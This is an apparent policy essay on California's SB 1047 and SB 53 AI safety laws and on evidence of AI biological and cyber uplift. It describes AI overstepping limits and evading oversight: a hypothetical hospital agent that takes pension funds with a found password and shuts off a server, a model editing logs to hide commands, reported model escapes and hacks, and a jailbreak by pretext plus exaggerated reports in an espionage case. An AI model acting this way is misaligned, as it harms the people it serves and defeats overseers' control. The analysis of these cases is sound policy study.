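Newsom gave two reasons for signing SB 53. He said that the working group's report was a "roadmap" for regulating AI prudently and proactively, and that the federal government had no comprehensive policy. The first reason is plausible. He had commissioned the report and could hardly ignore it, and it let him sign a bill by the same senator without admitting that the veto had been a mistake. The second was already true in 2024, so it cannot explain the change by itself. He also promised businesses that California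 would align its rules with any federal standards that were at least as protective.

The Senate voted 37–0 for SB 53 before Wiener added the transparency rules in July. Because senators voted on a narrower bill, the vote is weaker evidence of their views of the danger than it seems.

Few people on either side have publicly changed their minds about the harms. Li opposed SB 1047 and later co-led the report behind SB 53, but she had never called the harms imaginary. The Chamber of Progress, which had compared SB 1047 to *Blade Runner*, also opposed SB 53, as did the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed it unless Wiener amended it.

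Supporters of a law had meanwhile begun to call some AI risks "speculative" too. The Assembly committee's staff noted that deepfakes, bias and violations of privacy had already affected people, but called loss of control and widespread harm by malicious users "more speculative risks". They saw this uncertainty as a dilemma for policymakers, because rules might prove unnecessary but waiting might leave society unprepared. A year earlier the same committee's staff had recommended SB 1047 as a safeguard against human extinction. By 2025 they could call such risks speculative and still support SB 53, because the case for a disclosure law did not depend on proving SB 1047's opponents wrong.

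The staff were less careful about marginal risk. They quoted the working group's advice to compare AI with older tools, then wrote that a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model could guide that person through making a new pathogen. That is the right comparison, but the staff asserted the difference without measuring it.

### The charge against later laws

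The working group noted in 2025 that legislators in New York and Illinois were also considering bills that would require frontier companies to publish safety protocols for the most severe risks and undergo yearly outside audits. New York's bill became the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

As more states took an interest, opponents increasingly accused the other side of exaggerating on purpose. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to capture regulators and blamed the company for a rush of state legislation. This accusation was about Anthropic's motives, which is a different claim from saying the harms were theoretical, because a company can have a selfish reason for giving a true warning.

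The accusation is also an odd reason to oppose a law like SB 53. Anyone who suspects Anthropic of inventing dangers should want the company to publish its test results and somebody independent to check them. The July version of SB 53 included a general ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a company can mislead people by overstating a risk as well as by hiding one.

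## The clauses on autonomous AI and loss of control

The science fiction objection applies most directly to SB 1047's provisions on AI models that act by themselves. These included a clause on crimes that a model carries out, a duty to report models that do things nobody asked for, and a duty to be able to switch a model off. All three were about loss of control, although the bill's findings and definitions didn't use that phrase.

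### Crimes without a criminal

The clause on autonomous conduct, the third of the bill's four kinds of critical harm, changed more than the others. In April 2024 the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff summarised it as covering damage by a model whose autonomous conduct "would be criminal if done by a human". In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed the bill with the committee's own changes marked, so that document contains two more versions. The last version is from the California Legislature's final text. The table also includes the two matching clauses of SB 53, from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive's copy of the law.

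| Version | How the model acts | What it does | Harm required |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Autonomously | Anything that would be criminal if a human did it | At least $500 million of damage |
| SB 1047, early June | Autonomously | Anything that would violate the Penal Code if a human did it with the necessary mental state, and that hurts someone or steals or harms property | At least $500 million of damage |
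| SB 1047, late June | Autonomously | Anything that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it with the requisite mental state | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage |
| SB 1047, final | With "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Causes death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss, through what would be a crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" if a human did it, or through soliciting or aiding such a crime | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage |
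| SB 53, clause B | With "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | A cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident |
| SB 53, clause C | "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Anything | The same |

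The March version covered every crime and relied on the $500 million threshold to exclude small cases. In late June the Assembly committee narrowed it to serious and violent felonies. California law lists the crimes in each category, such as murder, robbery and arson, but neither list includes ordinary fraud. An agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself) could therefore have defrauded banks of $600 million without coming under the clause, even though fraud is one of the crimes a computer could most easily commit. The final text covered fraud again because it included crimes that require intent.

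The final text also dropped the word "autonomously". A company whose employee glanced through an agent's log every morning could have argued that the agent was not autonomous, but it would have had more trouble denying that its oversight was limited. Inside Global Tech described the clause as covering "unsupervised acts", which is a little too narrow. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* kept almost the March wording even after the August amendments.

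The Legislature also included solicitation and aiding, which covers a model that gets a person to do the physical work. For example, an AI agent might pay a stranger to set fire to an electrical substation. A human who paid for the arson would be guilty of a crime, even if someone else lit the fire.

Developers would have had fewer defenses under this clause than under those on weapons and cyberattacks. The bill excluded harms that the developer's work did not cause or materially enable, and in their summary, supporters expected judges to ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage without the model. A developer could not make that argument when a model acts by itself, because there is no attacker.

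### A guilty mind for a machine

Most crimes require both an act and a state of mind. A woman who takes a stranger's suitcase from an airport carousel because it looks like hers hasn't committed theft, because theft requires an intention to take someone else's property. If an AI agent moves $600 million out of a pension fund, its log records the transfer, but courts have no accepted way to decide whether the agent intended to steal, or whether software can intend anything. If it can't, nothing a model does would count as a crime that requires intent, and the clause would never apply.

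The June drafts avoided the problem by having the court imagine a human who did the same thing with the "requisite mental state", so California would not have had to prove anything about the model's intentions. But this made the clause very broad. Suppose an unsupervised model miscalculates the dose of a drug and kills a hundred patients. A doctor who gave the same doses would be a murderer only if the error was deliberate, but the clause had the court assume intent, so it would have treated almost any fatal error by a model as murder.

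The final text dropped the reference to an imaginary human's mental state and limited the clause to crimes that require intent, recklessness (knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk) or gross negligence (falling far below ordinary care). It is still somewhat unclear what a court should imagine. The most sensible reading is that it would look at the model's conduct, as it does with human defendants, who seldom announce what they intend. Moving the $600 million in thousands of transfers, each just below the size that triggers a bank's alarm, would suggest an intent to steal, while getting a digit of the account number wrong would suggest carelessness.

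An automated system has come close to this scale of damage by accident. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital placed unintended orders that lost the firm about $440 million in under an hour. A slightly larger loss would have reached the bill's threshold, but it probably would have counted as a critical harm only if a human would have committed a crime by making the same trades.

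The reference to a machine's mental state would have let a court decide a case without asking whether the model had a mind, though it may look like the most fanciful phrase in any draft of the bill.

### Acting unasked

The "artificial intelligence safety incidents" that a developer had to report were events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in any of four ways:

- a model autonomously did something other than what a user had requested;
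- someone stole, misused or gained unauthorised access to the model's weights, or the weights escaped or got out by accident;
- technical or administrative controls failed critically;
- someone used the model without authorisation to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

The first item is narrower than it sounds. If a chatbot corrected the spelling in a document it was only supposed to translate, it would have done something nobody requested, but the developer would not have had to report it because the correction does not make a mass-casualty attack any more likely. In most cases, the developer would not have had to report the chatbot emailing the document to a stranger either, but would have had to if the document contained the access codes for a dam.

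The bill did not define "escape", a word that suggests a model breaking out but can also describe a leak of its weights, which are a computer file, because somebody left a server open. Before the committee's changes in June, a separate cybersecurity rule had required developers to prevent the weights from escaping their custody, in a phrase that also covered accidental release. The final definition covered both a leak and a model that copied itself elsewhere, and the difference would hardly matter to a hospital under attack. A developer would have had to report either within 72 hours if it raised the risk of a critical harm.

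The bill also required developers to take reasonable care that people could reliably trace a model's actions, and any critical harm that resulted, back to that model. This might mean keeping logs or giving each agent its own identifier. Without such records, a developer could blame a user, the user could blame the model, and nobody could prove either wrong.

The March draft barred a developer from starting to train a model if there was an unreasonable risk that an individual, "or the covered model itself", might use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. That phrase is the clearest sign in any of these texts that the drafters had in mind harm caused by the model itself. The Assembly committee removed the phrase in June, when it rewrote the training rule to depend on the risk of critical harm.

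### The off switch

The Senate committee's staff called the shutdown requirement a "kill switch", a name that did not help the bill. The version the Assembly committee received defined a full shutdown as stopping every copy of a model on any machine possessed or controlled by its developer or by a company that ran a large computing cluster. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that developers would have to build the switch into the model itself, which would make it hard to publish models for others to use.

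The committee's staff answered that a developer could put the switch in the hardware that trains or runs a model. They also limited the duty for modified and copied versions to those the developer controlled, and assured open-source programmers that the models they downloaded would not contain an "immutable kill switch". But their wording still included "a covered model" with no condition about who controlled it. The final text added that condition by defining a full shutdown as stopping the training of a model, the model itself if the developer controlled it, and every derivative the developer controlled.

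The bill mostly left developers to decide when to use the switch. It required them to describe in their safety protocols the conditions under which they would shut a model down, and to follow those protocols. They also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, which is a sensible precaution because suddenly turning off a model that many hospitals depend on may be more dangerous than leaving it running for an hour. Operators of large computing clusters also needed a switch for customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model.

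The shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's control. This limit answered the programmers' complaint, but it made the duty useless if a model escaped by copying itself to a server abroad, because the developer would no longer control that copy. Someone who feared a *Terminator* could therefore say that the bill did too little. The duty was much better suited to an ordinary failure, such as an agent on the developer's own computers that started deleting customers' files.

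In June the staff described remedies that included a court-ordered shutdown and the deletion of a model and its weights, in response to harm or an imminent threat. The final text mentioned neither shutdown nor deletion, but it let the Attorney General ask for an injunction, and a judge could presumably have ordered a shutdown through one.

### What SB 53 says about control

SB 53 is more direct about loss of control than SB 1047 was. In its findings, the Legislature refers to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", and gives AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and "loss of control" as examples. In the findings of SB 1047, the Legislature had warned of AI "not properly subject to human controls", but the only dangers it named were weapons that people might use AI to create.

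The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use of one, will contribute to harm on the scale in the table. Clause C does not require the model to do anything criminal. If an agent escaped its developer's control to keep a calculation running, and overloaded an air traffic network's computers without intending to hurt anyone, the deaths could count. SB 1047 could have covered this case only if the conduct amounted to a crime, or under another clause such as its catch-all.

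In other ways SB 53 is narrower. SB 1047 required $500 million of damage, while SB 53 requires more than $1 billion from a single incident and excludes losses in the value of shares. SB 53 lists cyberattacks and four crimes. Arson is not among them, so it counts only if the fire kills someone or the model has evaded control. The bill defines neither "cyberattack" nor "evading the control".

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds:

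1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true.
3. Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

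The fourth kind does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. Suppose a developer records every command its model runs, and the model edits the record to hide a forbidden one. The developer would not have to report this if it happened in a test built to see whether the model would do it, but might have to if it happened during ordinary work or in a test of something else. The law refers only to deception of the developer, so deceiving a customer is not enough.

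The third category produces odd results. A developer has to report a loss of control that breaks one person's arm, because any bodily injury is enough, but not one that costs a bank $900 million and hurts nobody, unless another category applies. This is partly due to late changes. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis from September, amendments to meet opponents' concerns had limited certain types of incident to those that resulted in harm. The law's chapter on whistleblowers still counts property damage from stolen weights, which may be left over from before the amendments.

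Developers normally have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the statute requires them to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a lawyers' alert, instead applies the 24-hour limit to incidents that involve death or serious injury. Under the statute, if someone has died but the danger is over, the developer has 15 days.

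The part of SB 53 closest to the fears of the bill's more alarmed supporters covers developers' internal use of their own models. A large developer, meaning one with revenue above $500 million, must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from that use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also normally send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of this risk every three months. An earlier version would have required developers to publish these assessments, but the Legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

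### One night in a hospital

Suppose a group of Californian hospitals pays a large developer for an AI agent to handle its invoices. The agent runs on the developer's computers, and its model is big and expensive enough to fall under both laws. A manager tells it to clear the overdue bills. It finds a password in an old email and uses it to take $30 million from the staff pension reserve to pay them. It also shuts down a server that keeps sending fraud alerts. Nobody had told it to touch the reserve or the server. Nurses use the same server to check which drugs to give, so the hospitals work from paper for nine hours, and two patients die after receiving the wrong doses.

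Under SB 1047, this would not have been a critical harm. The agent acted with limited oversight, and its conduct might well have been criminal if a human had done the same, but two deaths are not mass casualties on any normal reading, and the damage was far below $500 million. It would probably have been a safety incident, because an agent that does this in one hospital group might do it in many. The developer's lawyers could argue that the incident had revealed a risk without increasing it. If that argument failed, the developer would have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General.

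The state could have sought a penalty only if the developer had also broken one of its duties. For example, the developer might never have tested what the agent did with passwords it found, even though that behavior could lead to a critical harm. If a court found that this lack of care had caused the deaths, it could have imposed a civil penalty.

Under SB 53 the incident isn't catastrophic either, but the developer would probably have to report it as a loss of control that caused death. However, the law doesn't define loss of control. The developer could argue that the agent exceeded its instructions but that staff never lost control, because they cut it off as soon as they noticed. Under the definition used elsewhere in this debate, the answer depends on whether staff could readily correct it, and nine hours on paper suggests they could not.

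| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patients die | Report within 72 hours if the incident raised the risk of a critical harm | Report within 15 days as a loss of control |
| Staff notice in time and nobody is hurt | The same | No report, unless the agent deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| The agent is still running in other hospitals | The developer must be able to shut it down, and must weigh the disruption this would cause | No duty to be able to shut it down, but a warning within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
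| Largest civil penalty for a first violation | 10 percent of the computing cost, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | $1 million for failing to report or for breaking the developer's own safety framework |

The second row is the most important difference. A near miss is often the least harmful warning a regulator gets, and SB 53 doesn't cover most near misses. The last row also has a gap. A smaller company with a frontier model has to report the two deaths, but SB 53 sets no fine if it doesn't, because the law's penalties apply only to large developers.

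If the agent had done the same thing in 300 hospitals that night and killed 60 people, both laws would probably have treated it as the kind of disaster they were meant to prevent. Lawyers might still have argued over whether the 300 hospitals counted as a single incident under SB 53. SB 1047 did not require a single incident for autonomous conduct.

### Was the *Terminator* in the bill?

Wiener had told Lofgren that "Terminator" risks were not the focus of his bill, which is a fair description of the text. Only one of the four critical harms specifically concerned autonomous conduct, and it applied equally to a machine plotting against humanity and a bookkeeping agent emptying the wrong account by mistake. No provision depended on a model being conscious, hostile or more intelligent than people.

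The bill was partly about machines out of control, although Wiener's answer could leave the impression that it wasn't. The Assembly committee's staff used the phrase "rogue models" to explain the shutdown duty. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a release from his office, listed "automated crime" among the dangers. That phrase covers a model that commits crimes by itself, though most readers would probably think first of criminals using better software.

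The sponsors also said little about this part of the bill. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told KQED that people could support the bill without finding it plausible that an "AI-terminator" would wake up and kill everyone. He was right, because they could support it for its other clauses. But his examples of "relatively banal" catastrophes were hackers and foreign states attacking infrastructure, and biological weapons, which mostly illustrate misuse. He therefore did the least to defend the clause most exposed to the charge of science fiction, although an example like the hospital would have been just as banal.

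The bill did deal with loss of control, as some critics said, but those who said it dealt with killer robots were inferring much that it didn't say. The clause's wording is not enough to determine whether it was speculative.

SB 53 further complicates the critics' position, because Newsom signed it even though it sounds more like science fiction than anything in the final text of SB 1047. It names loss of control in its findings, makes evasion of control a kind of catastrophic risk and requires companies to report models that deceive them. One likely reason for the bolder language is that the governor's own expert group had by then listed loss of control among the risks with growing evidence, and the Legislature cited its report in the findings. It is also much easier for a company to describe how it handles a far-fetched danger than to prove in court that it took reasonable care against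 one. If the vocabulary had been the real obstacle in 2024, SB 53 should have been harder to pass.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. That summer, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the hack, which Wiener considers a mistake. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to amend the law to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Such conduct need not injure anyone or cost $1 billion, so it can fall outside SB 53's definitions, and a developer could comply with the law without reporting it.

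## Whether biological and cyber harms were hypothetical

Lofgren said the misuse that SB 1047 addressed was speculative, and Wiener said it was very tangible. Three questions bear on who was right: whether a model can give an attacker real help, whether anyone has tried to use one that way, and whether mass casualties or $500 million of damage have followed. The bill would have made developers test whether their models could give such help, while its opponents usually pointed out that no harm on that scale had occurred. The evidence has changed since 2024, much more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

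### Two biology studies from January 2024

By the time Lofgren and Wiener exchanged letters in August 2024, researchers had published at least two controlled experiments on whether language models help people plan biological attacks. Both measured marginal risk directly by comparing people who had a model and the internet with people who had only the internet.

The first came from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), researchers played the role of terrorists. Twelve teams of three people worked on four scenarios, one involving a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a language model from summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan.

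Four experts scored the biology of the plans and four scored the operation, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues multiplied the two scores and took the square root, so that a well-planned operation could not make up for unworkable biology. A team with 4.50 for its operation and 1.25 for its biology got 2.37, compared with 2.88 under an ordinary average.

| | Internet only | With model A | With model B |
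|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| Scenario 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64 percent of the time. No team wrote a plan that the experts considered satisfactory. Model A refused many questions, and model B answered more readily, but its users needed to check its claims.

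With only twelve teams, whose scores in the table vary widely, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of the models. Mouton and colleagues added three teams with different skills, and the best plan (5.24) came from one whose members were expert at getting round a model's safeguards. But fewer experts scored that plan, and the team succeeded mainly by reading published research carefully. The other two added teams knew little about biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25 even with a model's help.

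OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a larger trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4, and those biologists got a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did as well as biologists without it. None of the overall gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

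OpenAI's study had 100 participants, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. OpenAI also gave them no more than five hours and switched off GPT-4's browsing and data-analysis tools, and both restrictions may have made the model look less useful than it was. No one did laboratory work in either study.

### Whom the 2024 evidence supported

The two biology studies supported Lofgren's complaint that there was little scientific evidence for the harms in the bill. Wiener mentioned neither in his reply and relied instead on the impressions of experts who had tried newer models.

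The studies did not rule out the danger, however. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March, warned that the findings "should not be considered conclusive" because both experiments had serious limitations. Mouton and colleagues had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker. OpenAI thought that future systems, which were the subject of Wiener's bill, might offer malicious people sizeable benefits. The evidence in August 2024 suggested that existing models gave little help with planning a biological attack, but nobody knew whether later ones would give more. It was therefore fair to call the danger hypothetical but not to call it science fiction, since neither study gave any reason to think that such help was impossible.

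The evidence on cyberattacks was no stronger. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in April 2026, reports that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Gandhi's example of GPT-4 attacking websites was rudimentary, as he said himself. But the harm itself was not speculative, since in 2017 the NotPetya malware had done about twenty times as much damage as the bill's threshold. Nobody had shown, however, that a model could contribute much to an attack of that kind.

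### Novices in a real laboratory

Newsom's working group wrote in June 2025 that evidence of biological risk had grown, relying partly on warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company had shown that a novice could make a biological weapon with one of its models.

That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested something closer to this. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), they gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. The tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used only a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety filters switched off.

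The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet did (6.6 percent), as did four of the 77 with models (5.2 percent).

Models did seem to help with some of the work. In the model group, 68.8 percent of people succeeded in keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 smaller steps, and the model group reached 21 of them at a higher rate than the internet group. They then pooled all the tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

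Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often got DNA sequences wrong, and participants who used them lost some confidence in them between the second and eighth weeks. Over the same period, those with only the internet became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

### What the trial can rule out

A null result is a failure to find a statistically significant difference. It can mean that there is no difference or that the study was too small to detect one, and the range of uncertainty helps distinguish the two. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chances of success by three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half. If two more people in the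 model group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate.

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. They calculated that, because so few people finished, their trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

If you thought before the trial that models were equally likely to double a novice's odds or to do nothing, and that the trial had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, then a finding of no significant effect should lower your estimate for doubling from 50 percent to about 40 percent. If the two possibilities were instead tripling the odds and doing nothing, your estimate for tripling should fall from 50 percent to about 22 percent. The trial is thus fairly good evidence against dramatic help but weak evidence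 against moderate help.

The result was still evidence against the view that the models of mid-2025 could turn a patient amateur into a virologist. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 percent of the group using models would finish, about five times as many as did. Models had been outscoring experts on written biology tests, and the forecasters may have expected too much of that skill to carry over to laboratory work. This gap between test scores and laboratory results supports the sceptics, but they seldom raised it in 2024, when they mostly argued that no disaster had happened.

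The trial is much weaker evidence about other attackers. A trained biologist can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, and the CBRN clause in SB 1047 applied whoever the attacker was. The researchers also supplied the equipment and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain, so in that respect the trial was easier than real life. The models tested are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. One of their two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but they registered their main measure in advance, and the assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

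There is now also some evidence of attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of activity that the company says it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. WDBO, an American broadcaster, reports that this included research that could have led to biological weapons. The same research may also lead to a vaccine, and outsiders have only the company's word for what its users intended, but blocked requests are still a different kind of evidence from thought experiments.

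### From beginner tasks to whole networks

Cyber capabilities are easier to test than biological ones, because a researcher can build a copy of a company's network and let a model attack it without endangering anyone. AISI has done this since models became good enough. Taking over one of its simulated networks requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. Anthropic had shared it with selected organisations so that they could secure their software. It completed every step in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. On a separate set of expert-level problems, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

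The model failed on AISI's second network, which is modelled on systems that run industrial equipment and is therefore closer to the power grids in Wiener's examples. But in May, a newer version completed the second network in three of ten attempts and the first in six of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

AISI was asking whether a model could do this at all, and one success is enough to answer that, though ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The question in the biology trial was harder to settle. Some novices succeed without a model, so only a difference between the groups with and without one could show that models helped.

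The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold in a year. By February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year, and the newest models then exceeded that faster trend. Nobody yet knows whether this was a lasting acceleration or a single jump.

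These networks were easier targets than most real ones because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it access, and said it could not tell how the model would do against a well-defended one.

### What criminals and spies have done

People have been using models for real attacks since at least 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a large extortion operation and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware a model had written for him. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

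The best-known case became public in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) said that a group sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The group got Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for a security company.

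Claude's reports often exaggerated its findings and sometimes included passwords that did not work, so the spies had to check its results. Anthropic called this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic wrote to Newsom in August 2024 that it expected serious misuse within perhaps one to three years. It detected the espionage campaign about thirteen months later, in mid-September 2025. The forecast has held up well for cyberattacks, although Anthropic also supplied the evidence. The three-year period has not yet ended for biological weapons.

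By September 2026, Anthropic reported that less skilled attackers had adopted similar methods. One criminal group stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Another criminal broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A spy whom Anthropic links to Russia took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. None of these attackers used Anthropic's most capable models.

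These cases lack the control group that makes the biology studies useful. Espionage and data theft long predate chatbots, and nobody tested how much the attackers would have stolen without a model. Anthropic argues that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. That is plausible and fits AISI's results, but it is an investigator's judgement rather than a measurement.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

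OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts its models by how much harm they could do. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at that level in *Path to Astra*.

A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI based its decision on standard tests and expert assessments. The experts saw Astra find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks.

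This partly answers AISI's caveat about weak defences, since Astra's targets were well-protected software. But attacking a browser on a test machine is still different from attacking a power company with a security team watching its network.

The wording also changed between August and September, from "cannot rule out" to a positive claim by OpenAI about what Astra could do. "Cannot rule out" describes the limits of a test, and a developer can say it about a harmless model. OpenAI may gain from looking powerful, but under its own policy the September claim also required stronger safeguards, and the company had already delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen them.

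OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra, released on 3 September, as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. Most customers did not get its full cyber abilities. When people tested Astra by trying to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, it refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model. OpenAI uses further filters to catch what gets past the model. Under SB 1047, a developer would also have had to judge whether the risk remaining after such safeguards was unreasonable, but a court could have reviewed that judgement.

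### Measured against the bill's thresholds

None of the attacks described above resembles a mass-casualty event. In the biology trial, a few people produced a harmless virus, and AISI's networks existed only on its own computers.

The $500 million threshold is harder to apply. Anthropic gave no damage figure for the Chinese espionage campaign, and the value of stolen secrets is difficult to estimate. The theft from the software company's 200 customers would have reached the threshold if it had cost each of them $2.5 million. But the cyber clause also required the target to be critical infrastructure, which most companies are not. In the case closest to the bill's subject, a criminal extortion group claimed that it could control the chargers an energy company had installed in its customers' homes, but it had not done so.

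An attack could also cross the threshold without the public knowing. Victims rarely publish their full losses, and often only the attacker and the developer know that a model was involved. SB 1047 would have required the developer to report such an attack to the state.

The history of biological terrorism suggests that even a real increase in capability may add few deaths. Mouton and colleagues found that terrorists had used biological weapons in only 36 of 209,706 recorded attacks over about 50 years, and that these killed an average of one person for every four attacks. If models made such attacks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and nothing else changed, the expected number of deaths would still be small. The case for worrying rests on an attack unlike any of the 36, with an agent that spreads from person to person. Past attacks and a trial with a harmless virus are both poor guides to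 how likely that is.

### The sceptics' best reply

Sceptics can still argue that a test result is not a catastrophe. Companies rate their own products, laboratory tests leave out the defenders, and after two years of warnings, these cases have involved stolen data but no mass casualties. Some have made this argument about Mythos Preview, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many cyber tests and that no disaster followed its release.

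*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examines this argument using public evidence. It combined about 15 cyber tests and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Mythos Preview was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at turning known flaws into attacks. Some of the confusion arose because people compared GPT-5.5 with an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or used tests that both models had nearly mastered.

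The sceptics' case was stronger on finding new flaws. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found flaws better than earlier tools. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose in May to more than three times its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for the search, so Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from more searching.

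That search also supports the sceptics' case, because criminals can no longer use a flaw once a company has found and repaired it. If defenders keep gaining as much from models as attackers do, the damage may never approach the bill's thresholds, however well the models score on tests.

The claim that defenders will keep up is a serious argument, but it is no longer the one that a16z and the Chamber of Progress made in 2024, because anyone who makes it has accepted that models can attack. The lack of a disaster is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations and OpenAI restricted Astra's most dangerous abilities. Nobody has seen what would happen if anyone could use either model without safeguards. For the same reason, supporters of a law cannot claim that the safeguards prevented a catastrophe.

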